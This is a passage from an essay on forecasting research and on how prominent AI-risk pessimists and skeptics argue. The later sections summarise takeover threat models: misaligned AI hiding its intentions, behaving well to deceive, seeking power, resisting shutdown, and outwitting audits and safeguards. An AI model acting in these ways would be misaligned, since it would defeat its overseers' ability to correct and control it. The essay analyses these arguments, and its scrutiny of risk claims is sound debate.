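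The participants were also more alike than people in general. People who volunteer to have hundreds of forecasts scored, take two hours of tests and return for a second year probably don't hate being wrong. Their average score for open-mindedness was 5.91 out of 7, and nobody scored below 4. A trait that varies little within a group can't explain much of the difference in the group's results. If foxiness varied half as much among these volunteers as among people at large, a correlation of 0.09 in the tournament would correspond to about 0.18 in the wider population. Nobody measured how much narrower the volunteers' range was, so this example only shows that the effect of selection could be large.

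The tournament's questions had much shorter horizons than those in Tetlock's earlier study, where experts mostly looked one to five years ahead and hedgehogs fell furthest behind on the longest forecasts. A theory is less likely to mislead a forecaster on a question that closes in 109 days, because current conditions and the news already contain most of the answer. The tournament also needed questions with a clear answer by a fixed date, so it could not directly ask the larger questions that big theories address. Tetlock told the Edge seminar that policymakers care about such questions, for example whether China will become more aggressive, but that they can't go into a tournament as they stand.

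Strong views could also distort forecasts on narrow questions. Tetlock's example was whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters with strong feelings about Israel answered a different question, whether Israel had killed him, and said no. The best superforecasters listed several ways polonium might have got there, including an Israeli assassination, and gave a higher probability. The teams did find evidence of polonium.

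Whenever a question closed, the organisers recalculated everyone's Brier score, and they displayed the best forecasters on leader boards. Many of Tetlock's original experts, by contrast, waited years to find out whether they had been right. Tetlock said at the seminar that even the most opinionated hedgehogs become "a little more circumspect" in a tournament. There is indirect evidence that practice reduces the differences between forecasters. The correlation between Ravens test scores and Brier scores, where lower is better, weakened from −0.22 on the first 50 questions to −0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues didn't report the same comparison for thinking style, so it is only a guess that its correlation with accuracy also weakened.

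Training may have had a similar effect. The team taught a random group of its forecasters to start from reference classes, average several estimates and watch for wishful thinking, which foxes are supposed to do by temperament. Tetlock estimated that the exercises took about an hour and improved probability judgment by about 10% over the year. In the table above, training is nearly twice as strongly correlated with accuracy as hedgehog style is. The link between training and accuracy is also causal, because the team assigned training at random, which can't be done with thinking style.

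These explanations aren't exclusive, and no experiment has separated them. They have different implications for judging people who argue about distant events. If the effect shrank because forecasters had short horizons and constant feedback, it may be larger in fields where forecasts take decades to resolve. If the original finding was partly luck, the effect is small everywhere.

Past scores predict a forecaster's accuracy much better than thinking style does. After the first 25 questions had closed, Mellers and colleagues picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had attempted an average of about 15 questions each. Over the rest of the two years, the groups differed by 0.54 on the standardised score. The expected difference between the 100 most foxlike and 100 most hedgehog-like forecasters is about 0.08.

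But forecasting scores take time to collect, since a question may take months or years to resolve. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) addresses this delay by using statistical models of test-taking to choose cognitive tests suited to each person, so that a shorter session gives a usable estimate of forecasting skill. The method measures how well people think rather than their thinking style. This is consistent with the tournament, where the Ravens test's correlation with accuracy was more than twice that of either style measure.

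### What open-minded people do differently

Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, ran three online experiments that suggest how open-mindedness might help, at least for simple tasks.

In their first experiment, 183 people saw objects scattered on a screen for four seconds, such as 47 balls in four colours. They had to say which kind was most common and give a range that they were 80% sure contained the total number. They could look again as often as they liked before answering, and looked 5.7 times on average. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking looked more often and answered more accurately. Need for cognition (enjoyment of hard thinking), grit and the tendency to hold out for the best option didn't predict accuracy. Participants were overconfident about the totals, since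 their 80% ranges contained the right number only 52% of the time on average.

In the second experiment, participants could not choose how much information to gather. Haran and colleagues showed 220 people the same objects two, five or eight times, with the number chosen at random. Open-mindedness made no difference to accuracy. So the open-minded participants in the first experiment were more accurate because they gathered more information, and there was no sign that they made better use of a given amount.

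In the third study, two hundred people predicted the winners of ten real American football games from a past season that the researchers didn't name. Before each prediction they could ask for facts, one at a time, about the teams' records, recent form and injuries. Open-minded people again asked for more facts, and they did better on the six games won by the team with the better record. In the other four games, which were upsets, people who asked for more facts did markedly worse (a correlation of −0.50 between facts requested and correct predictions). Open-minded people tended to do slightly worse on these games too, though that result fell just short of significance.

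Nobody knows in advance which games will be upsets, but gathering information helps over many forecasts if the information usually points the right way, as football records usually do. Football records are less clearly a good model for a subject with few precedents, where a diligent reader may collect a lot of evidence that all points in the same wrong direction.

The experiments test only part of what the term covers, as Haran and colleagues acknowledge, because participants had no prior opinion about the balls and so never had to weigh evidence against their own view. In the tournament, where people did have opinions, open-mindedness correlated at only 0.05 with how often forecasters revised and with how long they spent on a question. This provides little support for the idea that open-minded people forecast better by searching more, though neither figure records what they read.

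### Scoring style from a text

Public figures rarely fill in questionnaires, so researchers have to compare their thinking styles using what they write and say. The usual tool is integrative complexity, a score from 1 to 7 for how far a text recognises different perspectives and connects them. *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians*, a 2010 review, dates the first article using the measure to 1976 and names Tetlock as a leading contributor among the students of that article's author.

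Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock (2003), in *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance*, explain the procedure. A trained coder collects the paragraphs that a person has produced on some occasion, drops quotations and ironic remarks, and picks at least five at random. Each paragraph gets a score:

- 1 if it takes a single point of view and treats everything else as wrong or absent;
- 3 if it presents at least two views or dimensions as legitimate but doesn't connect them;
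- 5 if it connects them, for example by describing a trade-off or explaining why reasonable people disagree;
- 7 if it sets those connections within a general principle.

Coders give an even number to a paragraph that implies the next level but doesn't spell it out. A person's score is the average of their paragraph scores. To qualify, a coder must reach a correlation of at least 0.85 with an expert coder, which usually takes days of training.

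The score does not depend on what the author believes. A paragraph in favour of a war can score as high as one against it. This makes the measure attractive for heated subjects, because a coder can in principle apply it to both sides in the same way.

Two quite different kinds of paragraph can earn a high score. Take the question of whether a prime minister will call an early election. One invented forecaster writes:

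> She is well ahead in the polls, and an early vote would let her use that lead. However, her coalition partners would lose seats, and they can block the vote. I think she will wait, although a quarrel over the budget could change that.

Another writes:

> She will call it. She is well ahead in the polls. Moreover, the economy is about to slow down, so the lead won't last. Moreover, the opposition has just lost its leader and has no money for a campaign.

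The first passage has dialectical complexity because it weighs opposing considerations. The second has elaborative complexity because it brings in politics, economics and party finance, but every point supports the same conclusion. Counting the different considerations in each passage would make both writers look like foxes, but only the first writer shows any sign of having looked for reasons to doubt the answer.

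The psychologist Luke Conway and colleagues found that people whose writing was more dialectical held less extreme and less confident views, while those whose writing was more elaborative held more extreme and more confident ones. Forecasters of world politics are more often overconfident than underconfident, so one would expect accuracy to be more closely associated with dialectical complexity than with elaborative complexity.

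### Forecasters' own explanations

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, tested this on the rationales, or short explanations, that tournament forecasters write with their probabilities. The figures below come from the manuscript version, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*.

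Coding tens of thousands of rationales by hand would be impractical, so the researchers used a program by Conway and colleagues that automatically estimates integrative complexity and its dialectical and elaborative parts. For example, it scored two rationales on whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019. One, which scored 1.5, said that the country had recently tested short-range weapons, had no fear of testing and would test again to show its independence. The other, which scored 4, described a cycle of sanctions, provocation and aid. It noted that President Trump was busy with other crises and that North Korea might want attention, but that too much attention could cause trouble with China, and concluded that a launch was possible but not very likely.

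Karvetski and colleagues built a classifier to detect whether a rationale used a reference class, since no program for this existed. For each of 100 questions, they took one rationale that used a reference class and one that didn't, and trained the classifier on the words that distinguished them, such as "last", "year", "average" and "between". The classifier estimates the probability that a new rationale uses a reference class. One of the researchers then rated more than 300 other rationales by hand, without seeing the classifier's output, and these ratings correlated with the classifier's at 0.52. That is good enough for averages over many texts, but the classifier will often be wrong about a single text.

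Their first data set contained 27,507 usable rationales, averaging about 73 words, by 485 people whom IARPA had hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Karvetski and colleagues averaged each person's text scores and compared them with the person's accuracy relative to a consensus forecast made on the same day. A positive correlation means that higher text scores went with better forecasting. Dialectical complexity correlated with accuracy at 0.20, reference classes at 0.18, overall integrative complexity at 0.17 and elaborative complexity at 0.11.

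The length of a rationale correlated with accuracy at 0.12, and all of these text scores rose steeply with length. Elaborative complexity predicted accuracy no better than word count. Dialectical complexity and the use of reference classes did significantly better than word count, and dialectical complexity still correlated with accuracy at 0.16 or more when length was held fixed.

The second data set covered four years of the Good Judgment Project, with 69,263 rationales. The correlations were higher, at 0.32 for reference classes and 0.28 for dialectical complexity. But this group mixed people working alone with teams, trained people with untrained ones, and superforecasters with everyone else. Those conditions affected both how people wrote and how accurate they were, so they account for part of each correlation. The results from Mechanical Turk, where nobody worked in a team, are probably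 a better guide to differences between individuals. A correlation of 0.20 means that, in a random pair of people, the one with the more dialectical rationales is more accurate about 56% of the time.

This correlation is still about twice as strong as the one between accuracy and self-rated style in the earlier tournament. People may be poor judges of how they think. In the project's fourth year, forecasters ticked a box to say whether they had considered a reference class. Their answers correlated with accuracy at 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the classifier's scores for the same people's rationales.

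Even superforecasters' writing differed only modestly from other people's. By the researchers' estimates, a superforecaster writing 83 words in the fourth year would score about 2.0 for dialectical complexity, and an untrained person working alone and writing 28 words would score about 1.5. Length accounts for more than half of that gap. Both scores are near the bottom of the scale, and an essayist writing several pages would easily score higher without being a better forecaster.

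Karvetski and colleagues also tested how well the text features together could distinguish superforecasters' rationales from those of ordinary trained teams. Given one of each, their model would pick out the superforecaster's about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They measured this on the same rationales they used to fit the model, so it would do somewhat worse on new ones.

Cautious language was an unreliable sign of accuracy. Words such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems" went with accuracy among the Mechanical Turk workers (0.17) but hardly at all in the Good Judgment Project (0.03), and training made people more accurate while making them use fewer such words. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, a 2026 paper on forecasting tournaments, also distinguishes openness from vagueness. Its hypotheses are that signs of actively open-minded thinking in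 a rationale go with accuracy, and that guessing and "wallowing in uncertainty" go with inaccuracy. It also predicts that concrete reasoning goes with accuracy and abstract reasoning with inaccuracy, which would count against arguing from a general theory.

One of the project's experiments shows that people can easily change their writing without forecasting better. In the fourth year, the organisers told some trained forecasters that they would be judged on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines, not on accuracy. The average rationale grew from 46 to 62 words among people working alone and from 54 to 73 words in teams. Average accuracy was no better in either case (0.01 against 0.00 for individuals, 0.21 against 0.18 for teams, where higher is better). In a regression over all the conditions, this kind of accountability was associated with a small gain in accuracy, less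 than half that from training, although it increased the use of reference classes by as much as training did. A writer who knows that readers admire balance and base rates is in a similar position.

### Scoring public figures from their writing

Tournament forecasters write to explain a number and know their accuracy will be checked, whereas public figures mostly write to persuade. Karvetski and colleagues' evidence comes only from IARPA's tournaments. They recommended testing whether their measures also work in ideological debates and media commentary, where forecasts are vague and writers "often blur the distinction between analysis and advocacy".

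In those wider settings, the score may reflect the writer's strategy more than the writer's thinking. Suedfeld and colleagues call this impression management. A leader may speak simply to appear firm, or acknowledge the other side's concerns to appear reasonable while having no intention of giving way. One way to check is to compare public statements with private ones, assuming people have less reason to pose in private. Of five studies that made the comparison, two found the expected difference and three did not. Even private letters are imperfect evidence, since eminent people may expect them to be published.

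People who criticise an established policy also tend to express themselves less complexly than those in power who have to defend it. Members of Canada's governing party gave more complex speeches than members of the opposition. Successful revolutionaries tended to express themselves more complexly after taking power. A campaigner against AI development might score low for the same reason, however good their reasoning is.

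Having two values that conflict also raises a writer's complexity score. Before the American Civil War, moderates who opposed slavery but also wanted to preserve the Union wrote more complexly than either abolitionists or defenders of slavery. In a dispute over logging in British Columbia, the provincial government and its scientific panel scored higher than both the environmental activists and the timber companies. In such cases the score reflects how many things the writer is trying to protect. Someone who thinks, perhaps correctly, that one consideration outweighs all the others has no trade-off to describe.

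The audience and the occasion also change the score. Written texts tend to score higher than transcripts of speech, and texts composed at leisure higher than hurried ones. Students wrote more complexly when they expected to discuss their views with someone whose opinion they didn't know, and more complexly for an audience they knew agreed with them than for one they knew disagreed. A person's score can also vary widely under stress. The Confederate general Robert E. Lee scored 4.60 around the battle of Antietam and 1.50 at Spotsylvania, less than two years later, and his score rose again as soon as he had decided to surrender. A score based only on his writing from Spotsylvania would have understated his usual complexity.

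Ghostwriting seems to have little effect on the scores of leaders' texts. Suedfeld and colleagues report no consistent difference between leaders' personal letters and their public statements, perhaps because leaders edit important texts heavily or choose writers who think as they do. Translation between European languages makes no measurable difference either. Automated scoring is a separate concern because programs rely almost entirely on wording. According to Suedfeld and colleagues, phrases such as "on the other hand" may alert a coder to a complex structure but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

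A high complexity score doesn't mean that the author is right. Suedfeld and colleagues describe complexity as neutral with respect to both morality and correctness. In the 1930s Winston Churchill wrote about Nazi Germany in simple terms, as a gangster state that understood only force. Neville Chamberlain's policy was much more complex, since it tried to balance deterrence against what he took to be legitimate German concerns, and Hitler outmanoeuvred him. This doesn't contradict the tournament results. Suedfeld and colleagues chose Churchill with hindsight, and there were surely many people with equally simple views of other countries who were wrong and whom historians have no reason to mention. A weak average tendency over thousands of forecasts allows many such exceptions, so the score is very weak evidence about any single prediction.

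Integrative complexity is more useful for comparing similar cases, such as the same person at different times. Leaders' complexity has tended to fall before crises ended in war and to hold steady or rise when crises ended peacefully, and that pattern is informative whether their thinking changed or only their rhetoric. Comparing two people in a public dispute would take several texts by each, of the same kind and similar length, written for similar readers and at a similar distance from any crisis. The coder would need to separate dialectical from elaborative complexity and, ideally, not know who wrote what. Even then, if complexity were as strongly correlated with accuracy as it was among the Mechanical Turk workers, the comparison would identify the better forecaster about 56 times in 100.

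## How prominent AI risk pessimists and skeptics argue

A complexity score is a poor guide to any one writer's accuracy, but a reader can still compare an essay about AI with what Tetlock found hedgehogs doing. Five questions cover most of it:

1. Does the conclusion hang on one mechanism?
2. Does the author use that mechanism to settle many separate questions?
3. How extreme are the stated probabilities?
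4. What changes of mind are on record?
5. How does the author meet the strongest opposing argument?

Tetlock linked these habits to accuracy using questionnaires and scored forecasts. It is unproven that the same signs in an essay correlate with worse forecasts, and a writer may think differently in private.

### Three arguments about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. *IABIED Book Review*, a summary of the book and its critics, quotes the book's central claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

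Yudkowsky (2022) had already given his reasons in a more technical form in *AGI ruin*, which lists 43 of them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the thinking people can do.) MIRI's later edition has 36 numbered items and leaves the closing remarks on the state of the field unnumbered. Yudkowsky starts from three ideas. A system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal. Almost any goal gives it reasons to gather resources, keep itself running and hide its intentions until it is sure of winning. And nobody knows how to give a powerful system the goals its builders want (the "alignment" problem). He concludes that a system much smarter than people would probably kill everyone, without any hatred, because people are in the way.

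Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has also written about Berlin, reaches a much lower number from similar ideas. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lays out six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power, that make plans, and that understand how having power would help them.
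2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems of this kind that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the deployed systems will seek power on a large scale, doing more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. This will go as far as permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity.
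6. That would be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the other side in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, whose enormous effects took decades to arrive because firms, laws and habits change slowly. They think "superintelligence" is incoherent as usually conceived, and that people can keep control of AI without any scientific breakthrough. In a later guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they object to being taken for AI skeptics, since they expect AI to have profound effects. They are skeptics only in the narrower sense of doubting that AI will escape human control and cause a catastrophe.

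### The mechanism behind each conclusion

Yudkowsky argues that "practically all of the real lethality" comes from having to get alignment right the first time anyone runs a dangerously capable system, because a failure at that level kills everyone. He thinks the problem is solvable in principle. He writes that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked, and that researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future.

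Carlsmith's conclusion also depends on one mechanism, the incentive for capable planning systems to seek power because power helps with almost any objective. He divides the path from there to catastrophe into six steps, all of which belong to a single model. The argument feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong. But he only set out to estimate the risk from this mechanism by 2070, so someone who thinks AI might cause a catastrophe in another way would have to add that risk to his figure.

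Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a long series of steps separates a new AI capability from its effect on society. People build products with it, individuals learn to use them, and organisations change how they work. Since benefits and harms arise when somebody deploys AI, people have a chance to intervene at every step.

So the answer to the first question is yes for all three, but this is a weak sign of hedgehog thinking, because anyone who wants readers to follow a long argument will probably organise it around a main idea.

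### Many arguments and many models

*AGI Ruin* and *AI as Normal Technology* each contain dozens of supporting points from several fields. Whether they are the work of foxes depends on how those points are connected, though the breadth alone can make them look that way.

Suppose an investor gives five reasons to buy shares in a company: its sales, margins, cash, dividend and low debt. All five come from the company's own accounts, so if the accounts are false, the investor loses all five. A sixth reason, that customers are queuing outside the shops, would survive because the investor learned it in another way. The investor has six arguments but only two models, where a model is a way of reaching an answer that could still be right if the others were wrong.

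Suppose that someone offers five arguments for expecting a catastrophe, that each has a 60% chance of being sound, and that one sound argument is enough. If the arguments are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. But suppose all five depend on a premise that has a 70% chance of being true. Each argument has a 6 in 7 chance of being sound if the premise is true and no chance if it is false, so its overall chance is still 60%. The chance that at least one is sound is now 0.7 × (1 − (1/7)⁵), or just under 70%, and adding more arguments that depend on the same premise can't raise it above 70%. A reader who treats such arguments as independent will be far too confident in the conclusion.

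A reader can tell which case a text falls under by supposing that its central premise is false and checking which points still lead to the conclusion.

The problems listed in *AGI Ruin* would be less deadly if AI became dangerous by degrees, so that early failures did damage that people survived and learned from. Items 10 to 15 are mostly about alignment that holds in safe conditions and breaks in dangerous ones. Engineers would be able to watch it break and try again. Items 16 to 24 are mostly about training. Rewarding a system for some behaviour doesn't make it care about what the reward was meant to stand for, just as natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, yet people use contraception. That would still be true, but people would have time to discover it and look for remedies. Items 25 to 33 are about the difficulty of reading a system's thoughts or checking its plans, and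 items 34 to 36 are about the failure of schemes for setting AI systems against each other or confining them. These would also become hard engineering problems that might be solved. None of these items would then imply that everyone dies, as Yudkowsky concedes in his remark about unlimited retries.

Only a few of the items give reasons to believe the premise that people get only one attempt. In item 1 Yudkowsky cites AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, as a reason not to count on having time to react. He argues in item 2 that a sufficiently intelligent system could build up overwhelming power without needing human infrastructure, and in item 15 that capabilities are likely to grow fast. In items 12 to 14 he adds that some problems won't show up in weaker systems, so early experience may teach the wrong lessons. Most of the remaining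 items are reasons why the first attempt would fail, given that there is only one. A reader who thinks there is a 60% chance that people get only one attempt can accept all of those items, but this argument still shouldn't take their probability of catastrophe above 60%.

Critics of the book have challenged the same point. A review in Lawfare describes its thesis as unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. The last two both concern whether there is only one attempt. Carlsmith's fifth premise is about this too, and he is much less sure of the answer. He finds it plausible that AI systems will steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale, and that humans will contain these failures and tighten the rules after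 each one, as they cut back on nuclear power after accidents. He also thinks this could fail if capabilities grow too fast for anyone to learn from the failures, if safer systems lose out commercially to riskier ones, or if a misaligned system behaves well for years after release because rebellion isn't yet worth the risk.

There is also a good deal in *AGI Ruin* that doesn't fit the hedgehog label. On whether the first attempt would fail, Yudkowsky does have something like several models. His points about training draw on machine learning and evolution, those about rival developers on the spread of computer chips and published algorithms, and those about groups of AI systems on game theory. If engineers learned to read a system's thoughts, they might discover that it was planning to kill them, but he argues in item 26 that this wouldn't tell them how to build one that wasn't. (The points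 aren't all separate. Items 15, 16, 21 and 22 all use the example of human evolution, which he calls "our one data point" for a process of optimisation that produced general intelligence.)

Resting an argument on one premise isn't a mistake either. Anyone can be nearly certain what will happen to a skydiver without a parachute by considering only one mechanism. But that certainty comes from overwhelming experience of falling, and nobody has any experience of superintelligence. The dispute should therefore be about how well the few supporting considerations justify the premise, which depends little on how many there are.

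The same test works on *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI systems will not be "meaningfully more capable than humans acting with AI assistance", controlling them becomes much more tractable. They then list many ways to do it: auditing systems before release, monitoring them in use, limiting their access to what they need, installing circuit breakers and fail-safes, proving mathematically that critical code works as intended, and using simpler AI systems to watch over more capable ones.

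Now suppose the premise is false and some systems are much more capable than people working with AI. Such a system can hide things that auditors then miss, and it can look for ways around every limit people have thought of. Suppose three safeguards each stop 90% of dangerous failures. If they are independent, one failure in a thousand gets through. But if there is also a 5% chance that the system can outwit the designers of all three, the risk is about 5%, or fifty times higher, and a tenth similar safeguard would hardly reduce it. Assuming the safeguards are independent is the same error as with the investor's accounts, except that here it makes the risk look too small.

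The economic half of the essay holds up better under this test. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David's finding that the productivity gains from electricity took nearly forty years to appear, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. They also point to medical regulation, unwritten knowledge inside firms, and the social harm of experimenting on people as causes of delay. A very capable AI might speed some of this up, but hospitals and legislatures would still be slow. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that their economic and safety arguments overlap little, so a reader can accept one set without the other, but only "once we get past a few basic premises", chiefly that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible.

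That exception explains why Narayanan and Kapoor expect that, if they are wrong, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong". A forecaster who combines several independent models expects to be slightly wrong most of the time, because the models' errors partly cancel out, while one who relies on a single model should expect to be either right or wrong wholesale.

They also advise against mixing their view with that of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent. The two views rest on such different causal understandings, they write, that combining them risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". Tetlock's foxes would probably ignore this advice. A person can't coherently believe both accounts at once, but can give each some probability and average their predictions.

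### How many questions the mechanism settles

Yudkowsky combines the idea of a single attempt with the claim that several developers will be able to build dangerous AI soon after the first one does. He uses the two together to reject a wide range of safety proposals. If the leading developers agree to hold back, others will catch up (item 4). If someone builds only a weak and safe system, a rival will build a strong one (item 5). If people use AI only for tasks whose results they can check, the results won't be powerful enough to stop the rival (item 30). He repeatedly uses the phrase "six months later". Many of his objections look separate but depend on the claim about rivals, which readers may doubt if, for example, they expect governments to step in.

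MIRI's edition opens with the claims that people will soon build AI far smarter than themselves and that this is very dangerous, but Yudkowsky discusses only the second. He gives the example of an AI that destroys the world's advanced computer chips, but says he is only indicating how powerful a system would have to be to stop all its rivals, not proposing this.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply their observation that harm arises at deployment to economics, crime, international rivalry and the control of AI. They conclude from it that economic change will be gradual, that a race between countries to deploy models carelessly matters more than a race to develop them, and that the main defences against both criminal misuse and misaligned AI belong outside the models. It also underlies their objection to policies that restrict who can have powerful AI. This breadth is close to what Tetlock meant by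 extending a grand theory into many domains.

Their evidence for each is separate, however, and some of it goes against them. They test whether competition makes companies careless by looking at steamboats, meatpacking and aviation, where regulation ended races to cut safety costs, and at self-driving cars, where the companies with lax safety fell behind Waymo, which they describe as having the best safety record. They also discuss social media, where market forces failed and regulators acted slowly, and conclude that some uses of AI will go the same way. A committed hedgehog would have been more likely to explain away the social media example. They leave out military AI because they think it needs its own analysis.

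*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies" and then to "AI is normal technology". The first claim could be true for years without the others following. This is again a dispute about reference classes. Electricity took decades to change factories, but a dynamo could not make decisions, and how much weight the precedent deserves depends on whether that difference matters.

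Carlsmith rests much less of his argument on his mechanism. He gives separate reasons for each premise, and several have nothing to do with power-seeking. The probability that people will build planning systems, for instance, depends on whether planning proves useful for the work they want done, and he allows that collections of specialised programs might do that work instead. Because the premises are separate, other researchers can investigate them one at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, matches its claims about situational awareness, power-seeking and disempowerment to steps in Carlsmith's argument.

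### The stated probabilities

Yudkowsky's probabilities are about as extreme as they can be. He thinks people are not on course to get the chance of AI killing everyone below "probability roughly 1". He says he would accept a powerful AGI that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The title of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains no number, but it implies no survivors. However, these forecasts are conditional on someone building superintelligence with methods like today's, and Yudkowsky could hold them while assigning a modest probability to that. A forecaster may be justified in giving an event a 30% chance and giving its consequences, if it happens, a 99% chance.

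Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the book reaches "new heights of unambivalence" and explains why its authors might have wanted that. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might respond to a clear one, while others worried about AI think moderation keeps them on good terms with industry and government. The reviewer adds that both sides believe what they say. But people with the same beliefs would write in quite different tones under the two strategies, so the book's tone is weak evidence of how carefully its authors weighed the alternatives.

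Carlsmith gave the first premise 65%, the second 80% and the third 40%. These multiply to about 21%, and since his overall estimate in 2021 was about 5%, the last three premises must multiply to about a quarter. Someone who thinks he was too optimistic about alignment can raise the third premise from 40% to 80% and keep the rest, which doubles the overall estimate to about 10%. He calls his numbers unstable and says readers should hold them "very lightly".

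A moderate final probability doesn't prove that the author reasoned like a fox, because multiplying the probabilities of several premises can produce one. Yudkowsky has called this the "multiple stage fallacy", which Carlsmith cites. Six premises at 80% each multiply to 26%, and six at 95% multiply to 74%. People who are reluctant to say 95% will therefore get a low probability for almost any claim that they split into enough steps. They may also underestimate the later premises because they don't fully imagine a world in which the earlier ones had come true. For instance, if companies had already built planning systems that outperform the best humans and had found them hard to align, power-seeking would be more likely than it seems today.

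Carlsmith accepts that these biases are real. He adds an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and another version framed around whether things will be fine instead of whether they will go wrong. He also points out that his estimate is a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. But he argues that using few premises has the opposite fault, because it can hide how many things have to be true at once. Since either method can bias the estimate, a careful reader would want to see both.

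Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give any probability and say they describe what they see as the median outcome. They argue that estimates of AI risk have no foundation because AI risk has neither a useful reference class, as car accidents do, nor an exact model, as poker does. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers early in 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. They contrast it with nuclear war, where more observation would not remove much of the uncertainty.

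The distinction is clear enough, but calling a risk speculative doesn't make it smaller. Until the measurements came in, 2% was the right number to use in deciding whether to prepare for the asteroid, and it was a good reason to take the measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend research to reduce uncertainty, and they want policymakers to be ready to change course. But they also use the category to argue against drastic measures, which requires some view of how likely the catastrophe is, whether or not they attach a number to it. Calling a probability "incoherent" has much the same effect as setting it close to zero. Without numbers, it is also impossible to measure overconfidence.

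They do make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They admit it is unclear how much to allow for minor human limitations such as poor calibration. They also criticise an existing test of persuasion because subjects only had to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Both reservations are reasonable, but they leave room for argument about whether a given result refutes the prediction. Forecasting tournaments settle the terms beforehand for this reason.

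### Changes of mind on record

Carlsmith's change of view is the easiest to see, because his is the only one of the three records with a number before and after. He published his estimate of about 5% in April 2021, and in May 2022 he added a note that it had risen to more than 10%, leaving the original number and his reasons for it in place. Even so, nobody can tell whether he moved as far as the evidence required, because he didn't state how likely he had thought the intervening events were. He also gives a reason to distrust his own judgment, saying that the people he talks to most about AI are heavily selected for being worried about it. His move towards their view is therefore weaker evidence of open-mindedness than a move away from it would have been.

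Yudkowsky made a larger change much earlier. In 2000 he founded the institute that later became MIRI, aiming to speed up the creation of advanced AI, but within a few years he came to see advanced AI as a danger. This complete reversal on the main purpose of his work counts strongly against treating him as someone who can't change his mind. Since then he has become more pessimistic, and *AGI Ruin* contains little about his own mistakes. He is candid that MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down, but that failure supports his conclusion. He also recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and notes that this objection has become less common since the program AlphaFold 2 did it. This is a fair point, though hedgehogs tend to remember cases where their opponents were wrong.

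Another way to judge an author's openness is to ask what evidence would change their mind. In *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, 80,000 Hours lists *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, among critiques of the book. The charge of unfalsifiability has some force against *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky argues there that alignment problems may first appear at dangerous levels of capability, and that a system aware of its situation can behave well in order to deceive. If so, good behaviour by today's systems is hardly evidence against his view. But he does specify theoretical or technical breakthroughs that would count against it. Someone could describe a use for an AI that is too weak to be dangerous but strong enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, or find a general way to put a particular goal into a system and verify that it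 is there.

Narayanan and Kapoor set aside a great deal of evidence in a similar way. After the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 drew new readers to their essay, they wrote that GPT-5's failure to impress was a bad reason to agree with them, because their argument is about how slowly AI spreads, whatever its capabilities. By the same reasoning, they said, a breakthrough announced the next day shouldn't make anyone doubt them. They were admirably consistent in turning down support that many authors would have taken, but their position also means that news about AI's capabilities, the most visible kind of AI news, can't count against them.

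In the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor correct an earlier mistake. They had dismissed the common feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but now accept that it has a real cause. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, whereas the high price of a computer once gave people years to get used to the idea of the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has probably made adoption slightly faster, but they keep their main claim about diffusion. In a footnote, they go further and acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In the main text, however, they say their framework holds even then.

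### How each meets the strongest opposing argument

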